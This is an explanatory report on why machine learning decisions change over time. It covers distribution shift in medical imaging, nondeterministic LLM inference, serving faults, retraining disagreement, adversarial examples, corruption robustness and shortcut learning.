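# How machine learning adapts to new data, and whether its decisions stay reliable over time

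## How can a trained system's decisions change over time?

In machine learning, a program works out a decision rule from past examples, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote by hand. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, banks use them to spot fraud, and carmakers use them to recognise pedestrians and road signs. The rule reflects the examples, but patients, roads and machines keep changing, and makers replace the rule from time to time. A decision that was right at launch may therefore later be wrong, or the system may decide the same case differently. Whether a system repeats its decisions is a separate question from whether those decisions are right, though the two are easily confused.

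### From scans to a decision rule

To build a model that flags a lung disease from a chest scan, for example, developers might start with a few thousand scans, each with a label, "ill" or "healthy", from a doctor or a laboratory test. The computer represents each scan as a grid of brightness values. The model is a formula that turns these values into a score between 0 and 1, using adjustable numbers called parameters. A simple version might use only the size and density of a shadow on the lung. It would compute a × size + b × density + c, where a, b and c are the parameters, then convert the result to a number between 0 and 1. Models that process whole images can have millions of parameters.

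Training is the search for good parameter values. The computer runs the formula on a batch of labelled scans and measures how far the scores are from the labels. It then works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower that error, and shifts the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times. After training, the system is used for inference, which means it scores new patients' scans without changing its parameters. The hospital also needs a cut-off, and the system raises an alarm for every score above it. If the hospital lowers the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3, some decisions change even though the parameters stay the same.

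Developers test a finished model on labelled scans they kept out of training. These scans come from the same hospitals, machines and years as the training scans. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) points out that this practice assumes the test result will also hold for new patients, and that this assumption often fails in clinical use.

### Four causes of change

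Once the model is in use, the scans it receives can change, for example because the hospital buys a new scanner or a new infection arrives. The maker can also retrain or update the model, which changes its parameters and therefore its answers on some patients' old scans. Even without an update, the computation can vary slightly between two runs, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order. The model's decisions can also affect the data that arrive later, for example when a hospital sends only flagged patients for the test that would show who was ill.

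When the world changes but the model stays fixed, the model still gives the same scan the same score, but its accuracy changes. Updating the model changes the scores themselves. The US medical device regulator's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* (FDA) contrasts a locked model with a continual learning model, which takes in new data through a defined process and may then give a different output for the same input.

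The systems around a model can change even when the model itself is locked. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) notes that software updates to imaging systems can shift the data a model receives. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current to a technician, who follows it. The technician takes the wrong action even though no single component appears to have failed.

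### What can move in the data

Write x for an input, such as a scan, and y for the right answer. The distribution P(x, y) records how often each combination of the two occurs in a given setting. It splits into factors in two equivalent ways:

P(x, y) = P(y ∣ x) P(x) = P(x ∣ y) P(y)

P(x) is the mix of scans that arrive. P(y ∣ x) is the chance of each answer given a particular scan, which the model is trained to estimate. P(y) is how common each answer is, which for a disease is its prevalence. P(x ∣ y) describes what ill and healthy lungs look like on a scan. A distribution shift is any difference between P(x, y) in training and P(x, y) in use. It can happen over time or when the model is moved to another place. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* traces both kinds of shift to the same sources, including changes in patients, workflow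 and testing protocols.

In a covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y ∣ x) stays the same (statisticians call inputs "covariates"). *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes an extreme case in which a blood glucose system is trained on obese younger men and then used on older men who are not obese, with diabetes equally common in both groups. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a driving system's vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. In theory, a model that has learned P(y ∣ x) correctly still works after such a shift. Castro and colleagues note that a predictor stays valid in a new population if only the make-up of the population differs. But the training data must cover the new cases. If a model was trained on very few older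 people's lungs, it had little data to set its parameters for such cases, and its predictions for them are not guaranteed to be reliable.

Label shift means that P(y) changes while P(x ∣ y) stays the same. A disease may be rarer at one hospital than at another but still look identical on a scan. When a pedestrian detector moves from motorways to a city centre, its inputs contain far more pedestrians, though each looks much as before.

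Concept drift is a change in P(y ∣ x) while P(x) stays the same, so the same input now has a different right answer. Butler and colleagues cite the redefinition of sepsis. The Sepsis-2 criteria relied on signs of inflammation, while their successor, Sepsis-3, relies on organ dysfunction, so the same patient record could get a different label under each. Similarly, if a country lowers the speed limit in its towns, the right speed for a car falls even though the streets look the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks this as the most severe form of shift, which makes sense because a hospital that monitors only its incoming scans will not notice the change. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy unless someone knows how the labelling changed, and people may have to relabel part of the data.

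P(x ∣ y) can also change, for example when a new scanner renders the same disease differently. Real changes seldom affect only one factor, and Butler and colleagues call mixed shifts "more common than not in healthcare". Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for US roads and imported to the UK, where the vehicles, weather and road layout differ. They list this under covariate shift, but it also involves concept drift, because Britain drives on the left, so the same view of an empty road calls for a different lane.

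The right repair depends on which factor changed. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Its investigators see that the inputs have a different distribution there, so they try importance weighting, a standard remedy for covariate shift that counts a training case more heavily the more it resembles the new patients. This hardly helps. The two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient produces different readings at each, and the solution is to correct the measurements.

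### The names are not settled

Researchers who study continuous streams of data commonly call any change "concept drift", according to *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020). Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, also use this wide sense, covering any change in P(x, y), and separate "real" drift, where P(y ∣ x) changes, from "virtual" drift, where only P(x) does. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), on software that estimates what students know, uses the narrow sense given above. The meaning of "covariate shift" also varies. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes dropping the condition that P(y ∣ x) stays fixed. This report uses the narrow senses of both terms from here on because they are more useful for finding out why a system failed. The table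 adds synonyms from Khan and Sadaoui, from Castro and colleagues, and from *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026).

| Term | What moves | What stays | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y ∣ x) | population drift, population shift, virtual drift |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x ∣ y) | prior probability shift, target shift, prevalence shift |
| Concept drift | P(y ∣ x) | P(x) | concept shift, annotation shift, real drift |

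"Real drift" is only a rough match, since it also covers changes in P(y ∣ x) that result from a change in prevalence. Khan and Sadaoui also sort drift by speed. It can be sudden, as with the COVID-19 pandemic, or gradual, as when a machine wears out. Some drift recurs, for example every winter.

### The same test at two hospitals

Label shift can make a model perform much worse even when the model itself has not changed. Suppose the scan model has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of ill patients, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it clears 90% of healthy ones. At the first hospital, 10% of patients are ill. Out of 1,000 patients, the model flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and 90 of the 900 who are healthy, so half of its 180 alarms are correct.

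At the second hospital 2% of patients are ill. Now 20 patients in 1,000 are ill and the model flags 18. Of the 980 healthy patients it flags 98. Only 18 of the 116 alarms are true, about 15.5%. In general:

share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The model has the same parameters at both hospitals, gives the same scan the same score, and makes 900 correct decisions in every 1,000. But at the second hospital, its alarms are less likely to be correct and its all-clears more likely. Ten of the 820 cleared patients are ill at the first hospital, compared with 2 of 884 at the second.

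This also shows why label shift and concept drift are easy to confuse. A patient with a suspicious scan is now less likely to be ill, so P(y ∣ x) has changed, even though the disease's definition and its appearance on scans have not. This makes the model relatively easy to correct. Castro and colleagues explain that if the new prevalence is known, say from an epidemiological study, developers can adjust for the difference with Bayes' rule, of which the formula above is a case. If it is unknown, they can estimate it from the model's pattern of right and wrong answers.

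This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%, which may not be true. Butler and colleagues point out that hospital patients tend to be sicker than general practitioners' patients, who are often at an earlier stage of disease. Early disease may be fainter on a scan, in which case P(x ∣ y) has also changed.

### Accurate, calibrated, consistent, reliable

Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is a poor guide when a disease is rare. At the second hospital, a rule that labels every patient healthy would be 98% accurate, compared with the model's 90%, but would miss every patient who has the disease. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework by the US standards institute, advises developers to consider rates of false positives and false negatives, and to use test sets that represent the expected conditions of use.

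Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% chance of illness will turn out to be ill. Suppose the scan model gives a 50% chance of illness with every alarm and a 1.2% chance with every all-clear. Both figures are correct at the first hospital, but at the second the alarm figure is off by more than 34 percentage points. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies a common measure of calibration to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. The measure groups cases by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and outcome in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For the second hospital the average is just under 5 points, because most patients get an all-clear and the all-clear figure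 is nearly right. A modest average can therefore hide a large error among the patients the doctors will act on.

Consistency means giving the same decision on the same input, whether or not the decision is right. Rabanser and colleagues score it by running each task several times, taking the share p of successes, and computing (2p − 1)². A system that succeeds every time scores 1, and so does one that fails every time, because both are perfectly repeatable. A system that succeeds half the time scores 0.

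The scan model can be just as bad if it gives every patient a 2% chance of illness and therefore never raises an alarm. At the second hospital, where 2% of patients are ill, this version is perfectly consistent, 98% accurate and well calibrated, but it misses all 20 ill patients in every thousand. It lacks discrimination, the ability to give ill patients higher scores than healthy ones, which must be measured separately. Consistency and correctness can also diverge over time. If doctors change the definition of sepsis, a locked model will keep giving its old answers, which will now be wrong for some patients. An update that corrects those answers will make the model inconsistent with its earlier decisions.

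NIST, following an international standard, defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, over a given period and under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues use the word more broadly and count consistency as one part of it. NIST's definition can't be applied until someone states the requirement. If the hospitals ask only that the model catch at least 85% of ill patients, it meets the requirement at both. If they also ask that at least 40% of alarms be true, it fails at the second hospital from the first day. For self-driving cars, the conditions are called the operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather and other circumstances the designers planned for. Hodge and colleagues warn that no safety guarantee can be assumed to hold outside it.

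Pan and colleagues ask for a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence before anyone calls a system reliable. The evidence is valid only while those conditions stay materially the same. It may also become invalid when the maker changes the model or the software around it, so each change requires retesting the affected parts.

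## Does the same input always get the same decision?

The scan model compares one score with one cut-off, so a tiny arithmetic error matters only for a patient whose score is almost exactly at the cut-off. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, makes hundreds or thousands of choices to write a single answer, and each choice depends on the ones before it. Small errors therefore have many more chances to change the result, even when the model and the question stay the same.

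### From scores to words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the prompt and the text so far and computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores to probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

It then draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A high temperature T makes the probabilities more equal, and a low one concentrates them on the best-scoring tokens. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead, which engineers call greedy decoding. Without a random draw, the same prompt should always produce the same text, but in practice it often doesn't.

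### Why the arithmetic varies

Computers store most numbers with a fixed count of significant digits and round off the rest. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a three-digit example in which 1230 + 23.4 is 1253.4, which the computer rounds to 1250. Because of such rounding, the order of addition affects the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1, but (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 when it is added to 1e20 (a 1 followed by twenty zeros). In a test from the post, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gives 102 different totals.

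The scores in a language model come from many such sums. A common explanation for the variation, given in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), is that a graphics processor (GPU) does many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees, and points out that the operations in language model inference do not add numbers in order of arrival. When it multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, it got exactly the same result every time.

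It attributes the change in order to the way servers process several users' requests together, in a batch. When the batch is large, each GPU core can do whole sums on its own. Doing the same with a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the program splits a sum among several cores and then adds their results. This adds the same numbers in a different order. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

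Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) provide evidence for this view in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*. They ran a small model twice on the same inputs, one at a time, and its top-scoring token never changed. When they ran the inputs in a batch of 32, it changed at 62 of 32,640 steps. The effect also depends on input length. In another test, batching had no effect on inputs of 512 tokens, but with 384 tokens and batches of 8 or 16, it changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the steps. A developer who tested only with 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the system always gives the same result for the same input.

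A rounding error usually doesn't change which token ranks first unless two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. All 62 changes that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found were among the 4.3% of steps with the smallest gaps between the top two tokens. After such a change, the model continues from different text, so everything that follows can differ too.

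### A thousand runs of one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city.

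The company then rewrote the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. To measure the slowdown, the company sent 1,000 requests to a smaller model. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first repeatable version took 55, and an improved one took 42, about 62% longer than the standard.

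*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a widely used serving program, have since reduced this overhead to about 34%. But *LLM-42* (2026) points out that if even one request in a batch needs a repeatable answer, the whole batch has to use the slower kernels. In its test this cut the server's output by 56%, which may be why companies use the method mainly for debugging and verification. *LLM-42* instead generates text with the fast kernels, checks it against a repeatable calculation, and goes back where the two differ. *CoRun* (2026) also keeps the fast kernels, but pads each batch to control its shape. In its tests, this produced 15–324% more output than batch-invariant kernels. Fixing the kernels may not be enough, though. *Vosti* (2026) notes that the software that schedules requests and stores earlier results must also give the kernels the same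 input each time.

### Does the variation change the score?

Two different answers can both be right, as with Feynman's birthplace. To find out how often an answer changes between right and wrong, Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They also compared three number formats. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits per number, but BF16 uses 7 of them for the significant digits and FP16 uses 10. FP32 uses 32 bits, 23 of them for the digits, so it rounds much more finely.

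The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of accuracy across the 12 set-ups on AIME'24, a US school mathematics competition. The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
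| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The spread of 9.15 points on AIME'24 amounts to fewer than three problems, because the test has only 30 and each is worth 3.33 points. On MATH500, with 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Still, a developer who compares two models on AIME'24 with one run each could easily think one model is better when the difference in scores came from the machines they ran on.

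FP32 removes most of the variation but doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the parameters in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of the reasoning model's answers on MATH500 differed between set-ups, compared with more than 90% in BF16.

Two servers that run the same model can use different number formats. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared two formats, BF16 and FP16, on the same GPU, in a setup where each format always repeated its own output. Depending on the model and the task, 49–100% of prompts produced different text in the two formats. Often this made no practical difference. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote computer programs, only 26.2% of the texts were identical, but on 97.6% of the problems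 both programs passed or both failed. On 100 school mathematics problems, however, the same model got 27 right in BF16 and 28 in FP16, and 19 problems were right in only one of the two formats. That number may be high because the model failed most of the problems. For a model that solved 66% of them, only 2% changed between right and wrong.

### Making near-ties rarer

Du and colleagues also tried recalculating the final scores in FP32, but only when the top two were almost tied, which happened at about 1% of steps. With a small model, this raised the share of mathematics prompts that produced identical text from 41% to 63% and increased response time by less than 4%. The benefit disappeared with eight or more requests in a batch, so the method would help little on a busy server.

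Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to prevent near-ties by fine-tuning the model. They added a penalty to the usual training error:

total error = usual error + λ × max(0, m − (z₁ − z₂))

Here z₁ and z₂ are the top two scores, m is the gap the researchers want, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the gap is at least m, the penalty is zero. They set m to twice the 99.9th percentile of the rounding effects they measured, because an effect of that size could lower the leading score while another raised the runner-up by the same amount.

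The method produced 128 flips, compared with 197 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same mathematics problems. The share of answers that changed with batch size fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining flips occurred at gaps as wide as before, because training cannot change how the hardware rounds. The researchers have fine-tuned only models with about half a billion parameters or fewer, and the benefit did not carry over from mathematics to programming.

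### The case for keeping variation

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that identical answers are the wrong goal. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and a single fixed answer hides the others. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in a thousand random draws, testers who look only at its greedy answer, built by taking the most likely next word at each step, may never see it. Random draws can also improve accuracy, as in self-consistency, a method that draws several solutions to a problem and takes the most common final answer. Joshi and colleagues would rather require that the frequencies of different answers, or their meaning, stay stable.

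These are good reasons to draw many answers, and repeatable arithmetic does not prevent that. Computers generate "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers. With batch-invariant kernels and a recorded seed, a tester can draw a thousand varied answers and later reproduce any of them. Variation from server load is different because nobody chose it and the user cannot replay it. Joshi and colleagues themselves distinguish deliberate sampling from such numerical noise.

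Reproducible arithmetic can also help when a model's answers are deliberately sampled at random. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for its own sampled answers. When the software that sampled the answers rounded numbers differently from the software that trained the model, the reward collapsed partway through training. Training went smoothly when both produced identical numbers, though a statistical correction for the mismatch also worked.

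### Faults in serving

Rounding can make a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. Du and colleagues saw a change on 19 problems, of which 9 were answered correctly only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16. Faults in the software around a model are more likely to make answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that affected Claude in August and September of that year.

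From 5 August, the company's system sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed requests among servers made the problem worse, and two days later it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. The system tended to send a user's next message to the same server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. From 25 August, a wrong setting on another group of servers occasionally caused the model to give a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

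The remaining fault involved rounding. Claude's software discards the least likely tokens before it draws one. The company had written this code for 16-bit numbers, but a compiler, the program that translates code for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. The steps then produced different results for which token was most probable, and the software sometimes discarded that token. Engineers had worked around the problem in December 2024. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, but this exposed another bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut returned completely wrong results with certain batch sizes, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

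Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, after weeks of complaints. Its tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company rolled back the faulty changes, corrected the routing, and said it would test quality continuously on its live servers. It reported the share of requests that went to the wrong servers, but not how much worse the answers were.

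### The same training, run twice

In all these cases the model's parameters stayed the same, but they change if developers repeat the training. Training usually starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. A different seed or a different sample of examples produces a different model. The two models may be equally accurate and still give different decisions for some individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity.

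Suppose developers train two versions of the scan model, each wrong about 10% of patients. Since there are only two possible answers, the versions disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong:

share of disagreements = error₁ + error₂ − 2 × (share on which both are wrong)

Two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on anywhere from none of the patients, if they make the same mistakes, to 20% of them, if their mistakes never overlap.

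In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), Cooper and colleagues propose a measure called self-consistency. Developers train many models on resampled versions of the data and work out how likely any two models are to agree about a particular person. If a share q of a large number of models answers "yes", this chance is q² + (1 − q)². It is 1 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly, in which case the decision about that person depends on which model the developers happened to keep.

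Cooper's dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), applies the measure to COMPAS, a set of records on US defendants that researchers use to predict reoffending. The models were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. For about 20% of the predictions, self-consistency was 0.5, no better than a coin toss. Developers who train only one model would not notice this inconsistency.

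Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured the same kind of disagreement on nine chemistry data sets, with tasks such as predicting whether a substance is toxic. For each data set they trained ten models, each on a bootstrap sample, which is the same size as the original data but made up of examples drawn from it at random, with repeats allowed. On average, two models differed in accuracy by only 1.3–4.2 percentage points, depending on the data set, but gave different labels to 8.0–21.8% of the test cases.

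On one of these sets, BACE, the models were 77.9% accurate on average, and any two disagreed on 16.1% of the molecules. The formula above implies that both models are wrong on roughly 14% of the molecules, and that each alone is wrong on about another 8%. On the three most unbalanced data sets, predictions for the rarer class were two to four times as unstable as those for the common one. If the same is true of medical scans, decisions about ill patients would be the least stable.

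Two bootstrap samples share only about 40% of the original examples. A hospital that retrains on its old scans plus a few new ones would reuse much more of its data, and might see fewer changed decisions. But the problem also occurs outside chemistry and without resampling. Prastalo and Jablonka cite a 2023 study in which Riley and Collins retrained clinical models on 1,000 bootstrap samples and found that individual patients' estimated risks varied considerably. Prastalo and Jablonka also cite 2021 work on image recognition by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, in which models trained on exactly the same data disagreed.

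Averaging several models can reduce disagreement between retrainings, depending on how the models differ. Prastalo and Jablonka averaged five models trained on different bootstrap samples, which cut disagreement by 40–54% but took five times the computation of a single model. Averaging five models with different seeds but the same bootstrap sample did not reduce disagreement consistently. They also trained two models together on different samples, with a penalty for disagreement between them. This cut disagreement by a median of 65% with only twice the computation, but lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average.

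Training the model one extra time can also show which decisions are likely to change with retraining. When the researchers ranked test cases by how much two models disagreed about them, the top 30% accounted for 48–83% of label changes across the ten retrainings. Developers could send these cases to a person for review.

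## How small a difference in the input can change the decision?

Two scans of the same patient are never exactly alike, because the patient moves and the scanner adds noise. Most of these differences don't change the model's decision. Whether one does depends on how close the scan already was to getting the other answer, and on which values change and in which direction.

### Boundaries and margins

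The simplest models use a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant b, like the earlier formula for a lung shadow, and raise an alarm if the total is above zero. Inputs whose total is exactly zero form the decision boundary. An input's margin is its distance from that boundary:

margin = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖

Here w · x + b is the total, and ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The length of a change to the input is likewise the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that no change shorter than the margin can alter such a model's decision.

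Suppose a scan has 10,000 brightness values between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Someone lowers each value by 0.01 where the weight is positive and raises it by 0.01 where the weight is negative. That is less than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, so a person would hardly notice. Each change lowers the total by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but 10,000 of them lower it by 1.0. A scan with a total of 0.8 drops to −0.2, and the model no longer raises an alarm. Under the usual conversion to probabilities, the model's estimate falls from 69% to 45%.

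The effect depends heavily on the direction of each change. If a coin toss decided whether each value went up or down by 0.01, most of the effects would cancel and the total would typically move by about 0.01, a hundred times less than if every change pushed it the same way. A model can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail when someone chooses the changes to alter its decision.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave this explanation in general form. If there are n input values and the weights have average size m, moving each value by ε can shift the total by ε × m × n. The shift grows with the number of values, even though no value moves by more than ε. Neural networks have curved boundaries, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that over short distances the networks behave much like this simple model.

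### Deliberately chosen changes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to cause a wrong decision. Finding one takes nearly the same calculation as training, but the pixels are adjusted instead of the parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the brightness of every pixel by a quarter of the full range, in whichever direction raised the error. A simple model trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s was wrong on 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of altered ones. The changes were visible, but people could still read the digits.

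The main defence is adversarial training, which adds altered images with their correct labels to the training data. It cut one network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the rate between 86% and 91%, as would be expected if the effects of random changes mostly cancel out.

That was in 2014, and the defence is still only partial. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used four of the stronger adversarially trained models for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. An attack that could change each colour value by up to 4 levels out of 255 reduced the accuracy of the best model, Swin-L, from 79.7% to 62.3%, and that of ResNet-101 from 71.0% to 42.2%.

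Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same design. The adversarially trained models averaged 73.1% accuracy on unaltered photographs, 8.5 points below their ordinary counterparts, and 46.7% under attack. That loss may be worth accepting for a spam filter, since spammers have good reason to tamper with their messages, but it is harder to justify for a hospital where nobody is altering the scans.

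### Blur, fog and a different camera

Corruption benchmarks measure how far accuracy falls when researchers add blur, snow or noise to test images, rather than changes designed to fool the model. Accuracy fell sharply on ImageNet-C, a benchmark from 2019. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that ResNet-50, a standard classifier of the time, was right on 75.9% of clean images but only 19.7% of heavily pixelated ones.

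Newer systems handle most kinds of image damage much better, but have some odd weak points. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested open vision-language models, which answer questions about images, under 133 kinds and strengths of corruption. On MMBench, a test of visual perception, the nine models in the main comparison scored 85–91% on clean images. Depending on the model, 64–91% of the mild corruptions lowered the score by at most one percentage point.

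How bad an image looked to a person was a poor predictor of how many points the models lost. Severe darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while a mild "glass blur", which looks like a view through frosted glass, lowered them by 8.1. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling and warping. Larger models were not clearly safer, as the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model had a slightly worse maximum loss than the 4-billion one. Since many systems resize images before the model receives them, a change to that step could do more harm than bad weather, and a test that only makes images gradually darker or noisier would miss the problem.

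In a moving car, the image also changes from frame to frame. Before the fatal Tempe crash of 2018, the car's software kept changing its label for the pedestrian.

### Cues that merely accompanied the answer

A pen mark beside a mole can also change a model's diagnosis. D'Amour and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Winkler and others of a skin cancer model that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink was a very good clue in the training images because it showed that a doctor had found the lesion suspicious, possibly from evidence not visible in the photograph. But the model is meant to help doctors make that judgement, so the ink would often be absent when they use the model.

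Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists other medical examples, including chest drains and left-right markers on X-rays, and the make of an MRI scanner. A chest drain is a treatment, so a model that relies on drains will find the patients doctors have already diagnosed and miss the untreated ones.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, points out that a model may encode a cue, such as the scanner or the hospital, without using it. To test whether the model uses the cue, the review recommends changing it while keeping the clinical content the same. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a controlled experiment of this kind, in which researchers added a small patch to some of the dog pictures in a training set. The more dog pictures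 had the patch, the worse the model did on ships with a patch and on dogs without one.

The same approach works on whole images. When Saxena and colleagues removed the pictures from MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with ten options each, accuracy fell by only 7–17 points. The smallest Qwen model scored 31.5% with the pictures and 24.4% without them, while guessing would give 10%. Some of the score without pictures is legitimate, since general knowledge can rule out absurd options, but most of that model's score does not measure how well it handles images.

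### Equal scores, different failures

Any accurate model trained on the inked photographs would tend to use the ink. In other cases, the data do not determine which cue a model will use, so the cue depends on chance. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. A training procedure can produce different models that are equally accurate, and nothing in the procedure favours the ones that will work elsewhere.

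They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and 2.4 percentage points on heavily pixelated ones. Retrained models also disagree about some familiar cases, as the chemistry experiments showed, but they disagree more about unfamiliar ones. Two of these models gave different labels to 24.5% of ordinary photographs of 113 kinds of object, and to 50.9% of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual positions and settings.

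One of their medical cases is a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The researchers made ten versions that differed only in the random starting values for fine-tuning, and tested them on a type of camera not in the training data. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one. AUC varied more between versions on the new camera (287 images) than on the standard test (3,712 images). A statistical test that allowed for the extra variation expected from fewer images still found a difference (z = 2.47, p = 0.007). Two of the versions had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one, so a hospital that compared them on its old cameras would have had no reason to prefer either.

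The researchers found the same problem in a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. Fifteen versions scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure of precision and recall. When the researchers shifted the time of day in the records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more. Two versions that differed only in their seed each changed many decisions, mostly at different points in patients' records.

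The model did not need the time of day, since a version trained without it did equally well on the ordinary test. The problem therefore looks fixable, because developers can train several models and keep one that passes tests designed for the place where they will use it. Averaging the models reduced disagreement in the chemistry experiments, but it is less certain to help here. D'Amour and colleagues warn that an average of good and bad models may do worse on such tests than one carefully chosen model.

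### Rewording a question

For a language model, a small difference might be a synonym or a new sentence order. Many early studies found that such changes had large effects, but Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute much of this to the scoring. They gave seven models the same questions with 12 wordings of the instructions. With a rigid scoring method, Gemma-2's accuracy on school science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

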